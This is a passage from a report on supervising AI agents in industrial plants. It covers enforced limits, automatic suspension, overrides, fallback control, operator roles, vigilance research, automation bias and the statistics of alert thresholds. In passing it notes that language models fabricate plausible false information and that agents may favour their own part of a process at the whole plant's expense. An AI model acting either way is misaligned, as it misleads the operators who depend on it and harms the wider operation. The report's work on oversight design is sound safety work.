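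CISA's guidance of December 2025 treats passive and active AI differently for much the same reason. It advises caution with active systems, which directly influence control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to create points at which a person intervenes. In the invented plant, one such point could be a disagreement of more than three degrees between two temperature sensors. Another could be the start of a new batch, when the agent would wait for the operator to confirm the recipe.

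The guidance also tells owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the system. According to the guidance, AI is probably not reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. It warns against using language models for safety decisions, partly because they tend to fabricate plausible but false information that a hurried operator could easily believe. The guidance is voluntary, and each plant has to work out for itself how much time its operators need.

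### Limits, suspension, override and fallback

Enforced limits, such as the PLC's limits on the cooling flow, restrict what the agent can do even if it tries to exceed them. In *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley argue more generally that something other than the agent should check every proposed action, because an agent with direct authority to act is a single point of failure. In Google's system, the AI's proposed actions had to satisfy constraints that the data centre operators had defined, and the local control system then checked the instructions against its own constraints.

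Limits make an agent safer but less useful. Gamble and Gao write that Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, and so gave up some energy savings.

Automatic suspension takes control away from the agent without waiting for a person. Manditereza calls this a circuit breaker. For example, if an agent makes adjustments far more often than it has in the past, the system restricts it to monitoring and alerts a supervisor. CISA similarly recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. Bengio and colleagues say the monitor must run independently of the agent and not rely on its reports.

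The invented plant suspends the cooling agent if it sends no signal for 30 seconds, or if it reverses direction more than ten times in ten minutes. Both thresholds can produce false positives, and each unnecessary suspension gives the operator extra work and makes it more tempting to switch the protection off. The plant could reduce this problem by first narrowing the range of flows available to the agent and suspending it only if the odd behaviour continues. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar graduated response, IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by restricting how often an agent can act and ends with a permanent shutdown.

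An override lets the operator take control. Manditereza recommends a single, unambiguous command available at workstations, on mobile devices and perhaps as a physical button in the control room. Bengio and colleagues want the mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot interfere with it. They also note that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to let people interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. In the invented plant, the operator's switch disconnects the agent at the PLC, so the switch works even if the agent's software has frozen.

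The reactor still needs cooling after the agent is suspended. If the agent stopped and left the valve where it was, a flow that suited a quiet reactor would be too low for the next reaction. This is why van Schalkwyk and Whiteley warn that an abrupt halt can leave a physical system in an unsafe state, and call for "graceful degradation" to simpler control modes. Such a fallback returns the system to conventional automation or manual control when an operator or an automatic check suspends the agent.

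In the invented plant, the PLC falls back to an ordinary temperature controller. The controller starts from the current flow and changes it gradually, so the switch does not disturb the reactor. Google's cooling system also switched smoothly to conventional rules when operators left AI control, or to a neutral state if the AI violated a safety constraint.

Bengio and colleagues also recommend ways to undo an agent's actions. That is easier with files than with chemicals.

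A fallback to manual control also requires operators who can still control the process themselves. CISA warns that staff may lose this ability if they rely heavily on AI. The invented plant therefore turns the cooling agent off for one shift a month, rotating among crews, so that operators stay in practice and engineers can test whether the fallback works.

### AI control at a chemical plant and in data centres

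Since 2022, except during a maintenance shutdown, an AI agent has controlled part of a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators previously adjusted two of the valves by hand because the existing automation could not do it well enough.

The automation company Yokogawa trained the agent on a simulator with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Operators then typed the agent's suggested values into the control system themselves before the agent was allowed to move the valves directly. In this report's terms, it was an advisory agent before it became a bounded-control agent.

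Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* includes an interview with the plant's staff about how they supervise the AI agent. The agent aims to keep the liquid within 5% of the target level. The plant has separate safety instrumentation, and the operators can stop the AI and return to the normal control system. Yet during the first 35 days, the AI moved the valves in ways that several operators had not thought of, and they phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop it.

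The operators who made those calls had a working override but were not sure they had the authority to use it. A phone call may do no harm when the liquid level changes slowly, but it would use up all the available time in a two-minute failure. Operators need to know beforehand that they can stop the agent without asking anyone, and that nobody will blame them if the agent turns out to have been right.

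Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials report that the agent controlled the column for almost a year, including the 35-day test, without any problems, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. They also report that it used 40% less steam than manual control had used to maintain the liquid level. ENEOS Materials officially adopted the agent in March 2023, and Yokogawa's later, undated interview page describes it as a routine part of operations.

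These are the companies' own figures for one column. The plant's staff now put the agent's reliability at 100%, but one year without problems is not enough to establish that. An agent that makes a serious error once a year on average, at random times, has a 37% chance of getting through a year without one. The limits and the fallback are therefore still necessary, even after a long successful run.

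Google's move to direct control in 2018 is an older example. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the best action that met the safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions, and operators could take back control from the AI at any time. Gamble and Gao report that the efficiency improvement grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. Data Centre Magazine (January 2026) still described the cooling AI in the present tense, but that is weak evidence of how Google runs or supervises it today.

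AI control is becoming an ordinary feature of industrial software. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). A plant could therefore acquire these functions in a routine upgrade without anyone deciding how to supervise them. CISA advises buyers to specify when they can enable or disable AI features and to keep that control with the operator.

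### Production management and the coordinating agent

An operator who watches one line cannot properly supervise an agent that directs several. Manditereza gives this job to production leaders, who check whether the agents together are meeting business goals, look for agents that improve their own part of the process at the expense of the whole, and decide whether to expand or restrict the agents' authority.

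A manager's review of results each morning is necessary but slow. It might show that the coordinating agent has been favouring one line for a week, but it would come far too late to stop bad instructions from reaching the reactors. Operators therefore have to keep supervising their own lines, with the power to refuse an instruction.

The two kinds of supervision together can still miss the shortage of cooling water that put this agent in tier 4. Suppose the plant has four lines, each needing up to 70 cubic metres of cooling water an hour, and a total supply of 240. That is enough for three lines at full heat, which need 210, but not for all four, which need 280. If the agent mistakes a running line for an idle one and starts the other three, the manager sees only that the plant is busy.

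The shortage could develop within minutes, so, following the time test, the plant has a fixed rule in its conventional control system: no batch may start unless there is enough cooling water for it and all the batches already running. The rule uses flow measurements from each line, regardless of the agent's estimates. The shift manager can also freeze the agent's instructions. The lines then finish their current batches and return to the last schedule a person approved.

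Bengio and colleagues cite research arguing that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system together, even without an attacker. The measures they describe include limits on how much damage a failure can do and checks on each sensitive action, which could stop one faulty agent from setting off a chain reaction. They also say that safety methods for multi-agent systems are less mature than those in other areas and are still being researched. Plants should therefore be reluctant to give a coordinating agent much authority.

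The nearest documented industrial case is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) says that several coordinated AI agents directly control acid gas removal there. The agents were trained on a simulator, introduced in three phases and connected to the existing control system to use the plant's safety functions. Initial results included 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less use of electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

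The agents at Fadhili work on one process and do not direct whole production lines, so their role is more modest than that of the hypothetical coordinating agent. Yokogawa also lists a significant decrease in manual intervention among the benefits. That probably makes the operators' work easier, but it also gives them less practice for when they have to take over.

### Where the published schemes disagree

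Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, start from risk instead of authority. They cross the AI's influence on a decision with the consequences of a wrong one, which include the severity and probability of harm and the chance of detecting the error in time. The result determines the oversight:

- **Human-on-the-loop**, for lower risks: the AI acts under continuous human supervision, and people step in when something looks wrong.
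- **Human-in-the-loop**, for medium and medium-high risks: a person approves the AI's output before anyone acts on it.
- **Human-in-command**, for the highest risks: people make the decisions and the AI only supports them.

Applied to the invented plant, their scheme, Manditereza's and CISA's guidance look roughly like this:

| Agent | Manditereza | Kandikatla and Radeljić | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
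| Monitoring | Periodic review by engineers | Continuous supervision | Logs, dashboards and regular reviews |
| Advisory | Approval of each recommendation | Approval, if the risk is at least medium | Recommendations go through the existing change process |
| Bounded-control | Real-time supervision by an operator | If the risk is high, the AI may only advise | Limit control without a person in the loop; add points for intervention |
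| Coordinating | Oversight by production leadership | If the risk is high, the AI may only advise | No separate category |

The sharpest disagreement is about the most dangerous uses. Manditereza would let a thoroughly tested agent make significant changes without real-time approval if it has strong safeguards and complete records. Kandikatla and Radeljić would not let it act at all where safety or lives are at stake. For example, they say decisions to shut down production need a person's approval or full human command.

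The supervision the cooling agent receives depends on whether engineers count its safeguards. Without them, its influence and possible consequences are high, so Kandikatla and Radeljić would allow it only to advise. But it makes an adjustment every minute, or 1,440 a day. At 20 seconds each, checking them would take an operator eight hours a day, and the operator would still be too slow for the fast failure. A high enough minimum flow lowers the risk to medium, a level they assign to both approval and continuous supervision.

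Neither scheme is much use until engineers have worked out what the limits prevent. Kandikatla and Radeljić's caution is right where a failure could kill someone and the plant depends on the agent to prevent it. But if independent equipment would prevent the harm, asking a person to approve every adjustment adds a lot of work and hardly any safety.

Bengio and colleagues would match oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, instead of assigning one kind to each agent. They would combine human approval, monitoring, reviews of many actions at once and help from other AI systems. They argue that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them. This is a good way to refine supervision within a tier. For example, the coordinating agent could reorder two paint batches by itself but need approval to start a reaction that nobody can stop.

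They would also relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Manditereza likewise suggests starting almost all new agents at the monitoring level. A good record is a sensible condition for more authority, but it is weak evidence about rare failures, as the arithmetic for a year without errors showed, so it should not replace the safeguards. As van Schalkwyk and Whiteley argue, higher autonomy requires more structured safety.

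None of these schemes comes with evidence that plants using it have fewer accidents. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate theirs with bank loans, student performance and hospital appointments, where a person usually has much longer than two minutes to correct a mistake.

### Does a low tier invite neglect?

People have limited attention, and graded supervision lets a plant use it where it can prevent the most harm. An operator who had to watch the vibration agent all day would have less time for the reactor. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that requiring human approval for every AI system would be slow and burdensome. If operators have to approve hundreds of harmless actions, they may well approve a dangerous one too.

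A low tier can give managers an excuse to postpone the review when the engineers are busy. The agent then keeps running with nobody clearly responsible for it, and its threshold gradually stops fitting the plant. Neglect is harder to notice in a monitoring agent, which may simply stop raising alerts, than in a cooling agent, which would soon cause visible trouble. Manditereza's scheme could encourage this neglect because it describes monitoring as the lowest risk on the grounds that the agent cannot affect physical systems. That overlooks the danger, described earlier, that people come to rely on the agent and stop doing their own checks.

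This objection is serious, but supervising every agent in real time would not answer it, because watching a screen on which nothing happens is a poor way to find a missed fault. A better answer is to make responsibility as clear in the lowest tier as in the others, even though that tier needs less frequent human attention. Manditereza recommends that every agent have a named owner who reviews its performance and investigates odd behaviour. For a predictive maintenance agent, the owner might be the maintenance engineering manager.

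A name and a date in a calendar are easy to ignore, so missing a review should also have a consequence. In the invented plant, if the review of the vibration agent is more than 30 days late, technicians have to measure every pump twice a week instead of once until someone completes the review. The maintenance manager pays for the extra hours.

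## Who supervises, and how much one person can supervise

A named owner is responsible for each agent, but the owner is often off shift when the agent goes wrong, so the people on shift need the authority to act without the owner. The plant also has to work out how many agents one operator can supervise, because an operator with too many will respond late when two need attention at once.

### The division of work

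In the invented plant, each agent has an accountable owner, a manager who decides whether the plant should use it and has the budget to fix it. The control-room operators deal with the agents minute to minute. Reliability engineers know how pumps fail and process engineers know how the column and reactors should behave, so both review the agents' results. The control engineer maintains the limits in the PLC and the fallback controller, and the safety engineer checks that the safety system stays independent. Production managers set priorities between the lines. The vendor supplies and repairs the model and must disclose its known weaknesses, but has no say in whether it is good enough.

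| | Monitoring | Advisory | Bounded-control | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owns** | Maintenance manager | Process engineering manager | Operations manager | Production manager |
| **Approves actions** | Nobody, as it takes none | Column operator, for each suggestion | Nobody, within the limits | Production manager, for the priorities only |
| **Watches** | Automatic sensor check | Column operator, when a suggestion arrives | Reactor operator, in real time | Shift manager; operators on their own lines |
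| **Reviews** | Reliability engineer | Process engineer | Process and control engineers | Process engineer and production manager |
| **Suspends** | Reliability engineer or shift manager | Column operator | Reactor operator or automatic check | Shift manager; operators can refuse instructions to their line |
| **Signs off** | Owner and a second reliability engineer | Owner and control engineer | Owner and safety engineer | Plant manager and safety engineer |

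Signing off means accepting the agent into service, or accepting a later change to its model, limits or tier. A remote model update by the vendor needs the same signatures as any other change.

In a real plant, each job title in the table would need a named person and a deputy to cover holidays. *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) similarly recommends starting with an accountable owner, a clearly defined task and a limited pilot, and expanding only after the team has evaluated the results.

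### Why the person who tunes an agent should not judge it alone

The engineer who tuned the vibration agent knows it better than anyone else in the plant, so their opinion is valuable. But they also have a reason to judge doubtful cases in the agent's favor.

Suppose the agent raised 40 alerts in a quarter. Technicians found a worn bearing in 10 cases, a sound one in 20, and slight marks that might have been early wear in the other 10. An engineer who counts the doubtful cases as real faults could honestly report that 50% of the alerts were right, while a sceptic who counts them as false would report 25%.

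Shared assumptions are probably a bigger problem than pride. An engineer who assumed the pumps always run at the same speed when choosing the threshold is likely to assume it again when looking for the cause of a missed fault. Someone who has never seen the model may ask about the speed straight away.

In the invented plant, the technician writes down what the bearing looked like before seeing the agent's score, and a second reliability engineer decides the doubtful cases. The engineer who tuned the agent attends the review and explains the results but does not sign them off. A plant with only one reliability engineer could exchange reviews with another site. It should not ask the vendor to do the reviews, because the vendor also tuned the model and wants to renew the contract.

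### Nights and shift changes

At three in the morning, the invented plant has operators, a shift manager and one engineer on call. Anyone on shift may suspend an agent they supervise or narrow its limits without phoning first, but may not widen the limits or raise an alert threshold, even if the alerts are annoying. Suspending an agent wastes some steam or water until the morning, while loosening a limit could remove a protection that the operators don't know they depend on.

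The plant also needs a rule for turning an agent back on. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise organisations to decide when and how control can return to the AI after a person has taken over. In the invented plant, the reactor operator can restart the cooling agent after a planned test. If an automatic check suspended the agent, it stays off until the control engineer has found the cause.

Information about an agent easily gets lost between shifts. The outgoing operator may have overridden the cooling agent twice since midnight, while the incoming operator sees only a normal flow on the screen. The written handover therefore lists:

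- which agents are on, off or restricted
- what people overrode, and why
- which sensors look doubtful
- any maintenance work that the agents have no data about.

The two operators record the minute when responsibility passes from one to the other. For 15 minutes around that time, the coordinating agent sends no new instructions and nobody starts a batch.

### What the law requires of people

US pipeline companies already have to put much of this in writing. Rule 49 CFR 195.446 covers pipelines that carry hazardous liquids, such as crude oil. eCFR's *Control room management*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, gives the current text. In this rule, a "controller" is the person in the control room and an "operator" is the company. Under paragraph (b), the company has to define:

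- the controller's authority and responsibility to make decisions and act during normal operations
- the controller's role when something abnormal happens, even if the controller was not the first to detect it
- the controller's role in an emergency, with the same condition
- a method of recording shift changes and handovers of responsibility
- the roles, responsibilities and qualifications of anyone else who can direct or supersede a controller's technical actions.

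Companies have had to comply with this paragraph since October 2011. It does not mention AI, but it suits AI agents well. An agent will often detect a problem first, and the controller still needs to know what to do next. The last item would cover a manager who can tell a controller to leave an agent running. An agent probably cannot have qualifications in this sense, so if an agent can overrule a controller, the company should name a qualified person who is responsible for the agent's instructions.

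When PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, issued the rule in 2009, it cited a study by federal accident investigators. They had looked into several accidents in which the control system showed signs of a leak before the controller began to respond, so more detection alone might not have helped. The rule also requires schedules that allow controllers eight hours of continuous sleep, a limit on working hours, and a yearly check that they have time to deal with incoming alarms.

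Two articles of the EU AI Act deal with the people who supervise high-risk systems. Article 14 covers design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the provider must enable supervisors to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

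The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work. If a supervisor has to ask permission to stop an agent, the plant would have trouble showing that the supervisor has the necessary authority.

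Neither article applies yet. Both start on the dates given earlier for high-risk systems, the first of which is in December 2027. For machinery, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to add human oversight requirements to the machinery rules, but not the duties in Article 26. A machine's manufacturer may therefore have to make oversight possible without the AI Act requiring the factory to assign anyone to oversee the machine.

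Providers and deployers of agents in every tier already have a milder duty. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but under the amended law they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

### How long people can watch for rare events

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth accepted a commission to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. His laboratory experiments began research on the vigilance decrement, the tendency of people to detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them.

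In one well-known version of the task, people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and respond when it occasionally makes a double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews more than 75 years of such experiments. Mackworth found a robust decline in performance after the first half hour, for sounds as well as images, and a control-room shift lasts many times longer than that. The decline often starts sooner. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that it typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

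Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay close attention had no effect. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched a dial and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and reacted more slowly as time passed. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both problems.

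Researchers still disagree about why people's monitoring performance declines over time. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the reason a central open question and list the supervision of industrial systems among the tasks that depend on sustained attention. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while. The right remedy for a plant depends on the cause. A clearer display might help with poor discrimination but would not help an operator who is looking elsewhere. If operators are reluctant to report, managers may need to stop criticising them for suspensions that turn out to be unnecessary.

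These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for some control-room work. A double step of a pointer lasts only a moment, whereas a falling coolant flow stays on the screen. Operators also make phone calls, answer alarms and talk to each other, which gives them some of the interruptions that helped in the laboratory. But air traffic controllers have varied work too, and the systematic review *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* still lists slower responses among their attention failures when automation handles the routine tasks. Performance can deteriorate without the controller or the supervisor noticing.

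It would therefore be unwise to treat an operator watching the screens as a safeguard for the cooling agent. The hypothetical plant uses alarms to draw attention to abnormal flows and temperatures, and its operators rotate between the reactor screens and other work every half hour. This rotation is based on the laboratory results and may need adjusting, since each change of operator involves a small handover.

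### Taking over from an agent

An operator who notices a problem still has to understand it and take control, which is harder for someone who has not been controlling the process. Johnson (2025) writes that more automation in human-centred industrial systems improves routine performance and reduces workload, but weakens people's awareness of the situation and their ability to recover from failures.

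Johnson's source for this is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. In some, the automation failed completely after working well for a while, and people had to do the task by hand. The researchers ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and measured how closely performance followed the ranking. On their scale, +1 means performance always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

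| Measure | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

The harm seemed most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. In a plant, an agent makes that shift when it goes from reporting that a column is running hot to recommending a steam setting. An advisory agent may therefore weaken its operator's ability to take over, even though the operator approves everything it does.

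Keeping part of the task with a person seems to help. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots' performance under manual control, partial automation and full automation. Under partial automation, a computer located and identified the target, but the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. How people use the time that automation frees also matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers' awareness was worse than in manual driving if they used the automation to do other things.

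How far such experiments apply to a refinery is disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they believe complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They prefer to derive design principles from observation. Their caution is reasonable, and a correlation of −0.34 should not go into a plant's safety calculation, but the direction of the effect is still a good reason to measure recovery at each plant. The invented plant times its operators on a simulator where they must take over a failing reactor without warning, and uses the slowest times in the time test for real-time supervision.

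Skills can also fade over months. If five crews take turns at the monthly shift without the cooling agent, each crew gets one such shift every five months, and an operator who is on holiday that day goes ten months between them. That is probably too little practice for a skill someone may need within minutes, so operators also practise on the simulator every month. The US pipeline rule requires companies to train controllers on a simulator or in tabletop exercises.

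Evidence about skill loss from newer AI agents is still mostly indirect. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for agents in computer-based jobs. After adding 233 reported incidents and failures, they classified 21.3% of the scenarios as capability erosion, which includes the loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee the agent. Most of these involved agents that assisted people instead of replacing them. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of scenarios from their own jobs at 4.03 out of 5 on average. Skill loss is therefore a believable risk, but the percentage is based on generated scenarios and doesn't measure how often skill loss happens in a plant.

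### Approving wrong advice

Automation bias is hard to resist because agreeing with a good agent is nearly always right. Suppose the hypothetical advisory agent makes a suggestion every 20 minutes and 99% of its suggestions are good. An operator who approves them all without looking is right 99% of the time. The agent makes 36 suggestions in a 12-hour shift, so the column operator sees a bad one about once every three shifts.

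Operators learn little from a bad steam setting, because the impure product may appear several hours later, when another crew is on shift. The nuclear regulators also describe the opposite problem, in which people distrust an AI system and second-guess everything it does. Rejecting good suggestions out of habit wastes steam, and rejections protect the plant better against unusual errors only if the operator actually checks the suggestions.

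Part of the difficulty is that operators cannot trace an AI model's reasoning as they can with simpler equipment. The regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits in a nuclear plant and readily see when one malfunctions. For the column, the nearest substitute is the comparison with the latest purity measurement, which doesn't use the model. The operator must type in the measured value before approving less steam. This is deliberately slower than pressing a button, but it can also become routine if the operator does it 36 times a shift.

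### Estimating one person's span

A person's span of supervision is the number of agents that person can supervise properly. Engineers can make a first estimate from how often the agents need attention:

*span = minutes available per hour ÷ (interventions per agent per hour × minutes per intervention)*

An intervention includes everything from reading the message to writing the log entry. False alerts count as interventions because they take time too. The figures should come from a trial, with nights recorded separately.

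Suppose the invented plant wants to use its cooling agent on more reactors. In the trial, each agent needs four minutes of attention 1.5 times an hour, or six minutes per hour. The operator spends half of each hour on other duties, which leaves 30 minutes for agents. One operator can therefore supervise an estimated five agents (30 ÷ 6).

That estimate treats the interventions as if they would queue politely. If they arrive at random, some will arrive while the operator is still busy with another one. For interventions of equal length, queueing theory gives the average delay:

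*average wait = share of time busy × minutes per intervention ÷ (2 × share of time free)*

| Agents | Work per hour | Chance that a new request has to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 minutes | 20% | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 48 minutes | 80% | 8 minutes |

Going from five agents to eight adds 60% more work but quadruples the average wait. The table's figures are also optimistic because they assume the operator drops all other duties the moment an agent needs attention.

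Requests often have a common cause, which is worse than random arrival. If a shared cooling-water pump trips, all five agents may need help at once. Under the limit on flow reductions, the operator has 30 minutes. A slow operator needs 25 of them, so an intervention can start at most five minutes late. Even if each reactor needs only four minutes of hands-on work, work on the five reactors starts 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 minutes late, and only the first two get help in time. Interlocks and safety systems have to protect the other three, whose batches may be lost.

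For simultaneous demands, the calculation becomes:

*span = 1 + (minutes to spare ÷ minutes per intervention, rounded down)*

Here that gives 1 + 1, or two agents, although the average suggested five. The plant could give each operator two reactors, or have a second operator ready to help. A better solution might be for every agent to fall back to the ordinary temperature controller as soon as the pump trips. If the fallback can handle the reduced supply, most of the requests can wait and a span closer to five becomes reasonable.

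Both formulas count only the times when someone knows an agent needs attention. A hundred agents that each need four minutes of help once a month add about half a minute of work per hour, so by these formulas one person could supervise them all. But that person would not know what normal behaviour looks like for most of them and would take much longer to diagnose a failure. Few interventions may also mean that nobody is noticing the failures. The invented plant therefore gives an operator another agent only after the operator has recovered from that agent's main failures on the simulator, including two failures at once.

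### When oversight exists only on paper

Critics of human oversight argue that companies often appoint a supervisor mainly so they can say they have one. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26. An interviewee in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a person looks over it.

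The evidence on attention and recovery supports the critics. A name in a table, including the table for the invented plant, does not show that the person would notice a failure or stop it in time. The legal requirement to help supervisors remain aware of automation bias may not change much either. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Mackworth's finding that urging people to be attentive had no effect also supports this doubt, although he studied missed signals rather than bad advice.

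The measures supported by experiments change the work itself. Breaks, brief interruptions and feedback helped in vigilance experiments, and pilots who kept the final decision responded faster than those who had handed everything over. Shah also recommends giving reviewers manageable workloads and the evidence behind each flag an agent raises. This advice is sensible, but it comes from a trade article, not a trial.

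Because feedback is difficult to give when real errors are rare, the advisory system at the invented plant shows the column operator a deliberately wrong suggestion about once a shift. Operators know this happens but not when. If the operator approves the suggestion, the software blocks it before it reaches the column and immediately explains what was wrong.

The plant needs many of these tests before it can draw conclusions. If an operator catches 20 planted errors out of 20, the operator's true miss rate could be as high as 14%, because someone who misses 14% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the operator would have to catch 59 in a row.

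The results will also look better than normal performance. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. When these disks appeared more often, within a range of 2% to 36% of trials, people found more of them but also raised more false alarms. Planted errors should likewise make operators catch more bad suggestions and reject more good ones. The plant therefore inserts errors permanently, rather than testing everyone for a month and assuming the result will last.

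If operators approve too many of the planted errors, the owner has to change the job. The agent could make fewer suggestions, so that operators have time to check each one, or the control system could reject steam settings outside a narrower range. If neither works, the plant should stop counting operator approval as a safeguard and reconsider the agent's risk tier.

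## How a threshold produces false and missed alerts

People can only respond to the alerts they receive, however well a plant divides up supervision. The alert threshold affects how many alerts are false and how many faults the agent misses.

### Healthy and faulty scores overlap

Suppose the invented plant's vibration agent scores pumps from 0 to 1, with healthy pumps averaging 0.3 and pumps with failing bearings averaging 0.6. The scores in each group form a bell-shaped (normal) curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two thirds of them lie within 0.1 of the group's average. The two curves overlap in the middle, so a score of 0.45 could come from a healthy pump that runs a little roughly or from one whose bearing has just begun to fail.

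| Threshold | Healthy pumps that cause an alert | Failing pumps that cause none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.45 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.13% | 50% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes more missed faults, and lowering it does the opposite. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the same trade-off for factory control charts. The engineer chooses the probability of a false alarm, which sets the control limits, and the probability of a missed alarm follows from that choice.

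To reduce both errors at once, engineers have to move the curves apart or narrow them, for example with a better sensor, a better model or more readings per decision. If a vendor promises fewer false alerts, the buyer should ask whether the model has improved or someone has only raised the threshold.

### Four figures that are easy to confuse

Engineers describe an agent's errors with several figures, which differ mainly in what they divide by:

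- *false-positive rate = false alerts ÷ all healthy cases*
- *detection rate = faults with an alert in time ÷ all faults*
- *precision = true alerts ÷ all alerts*
- *false alerts per day = false-positive rate × healthy cases checked per day*

Suppose the vibration agent checks 10,000 cases with a threshold of 0.5, and 100 of them are failing bearings. It raises alerts for 84 of the failing bearings and 225 of the 9,900 healthy ones. The detection rate is 84%, and the false-positive rate is 2.3%. The precision is 84 ÷ 309, or 27%.

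A report that gives only a "false alarm rate of 2.3%" is therefore likely to mislead. A maintenance manager could easily take it to mean that about 2 in 100 alerts are false, when 73 in 100 are. Accuracy, the share of all cases the agent gets right, is even less helpful. This agent's accuracy is 97.6%, but an agent that never raised an alert would score 99%, because 99% of the bearings are healthy.

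The names also vary between fields. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson uses "Bayesian detection rate" for the probability that an alarm is real, which is called precision here. Anyone comparing two products should ask for the counts behind the percentages.

A target stated in words can be as ambiguous as a percentage. CISA describes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The company wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but asks only that erroneous alarms be "rare". Whether a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 feels rare to the people who get the alerts depends on how often the agent checks.

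### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

The base rate is how often real faults occur among all the cases examined. Call it *b*, the detection rate *D* and the false-positive rate *F*. Out of *N* cases, *b × N* are faulty, and the agent raises *D × b × N* true alerts. The other *(1 − b) × N* are healthy, and they produce *F × (1 − b) × N* false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives Bayes' rule, with *N* cancelling out:

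*precision = (D × b) ÷ (D × b + F × (1 − b))*

For the vibration agent, with a base rate of 1 in 100, this gives the same 27% as before. If only 1 bearing in 1,000 were failing, precision would drop to 3.6%, even with the same agent and threshold. A vendor's precision figure from a test with many faults is therefore a poor guide to precision at a plant with few.

In a hypothetical fleet of 500 machines, an agent scores each machine every ten minutes, which makes 144 scores per machine and 72,000 across the fleet each day. Two new faults appear each week, and the agent detects 90% of them, or 1.8 a week on average.

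| | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per day | 72 | 7.2 |
| False alerts per week | 504 | 50.4 |
| Faults detected per week | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Precision | 0.36% | 3.4% |

Even at the lower rate, about 28 out of 29 alerts are false. Better detection would hardly help, because an agent that caught every fault would still reach a precision of only 3.8%. For half the alerts to be real, the agent could raise only 1.8 false alerts a week, or one in every 280,000 scores. Axelsson similarly argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how useful a system for detecting computer network intruders can be, and that the rate it needs may be too low to achieve.

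The fleet calculation simplifies several things:

- It treats practically all scores as coming from healthy machines, which is nearly true when faults are this rare.
- It keeps detection at 90% in both columns. Raising the threshold would normally lower detection, so the second column really describes a better agent.
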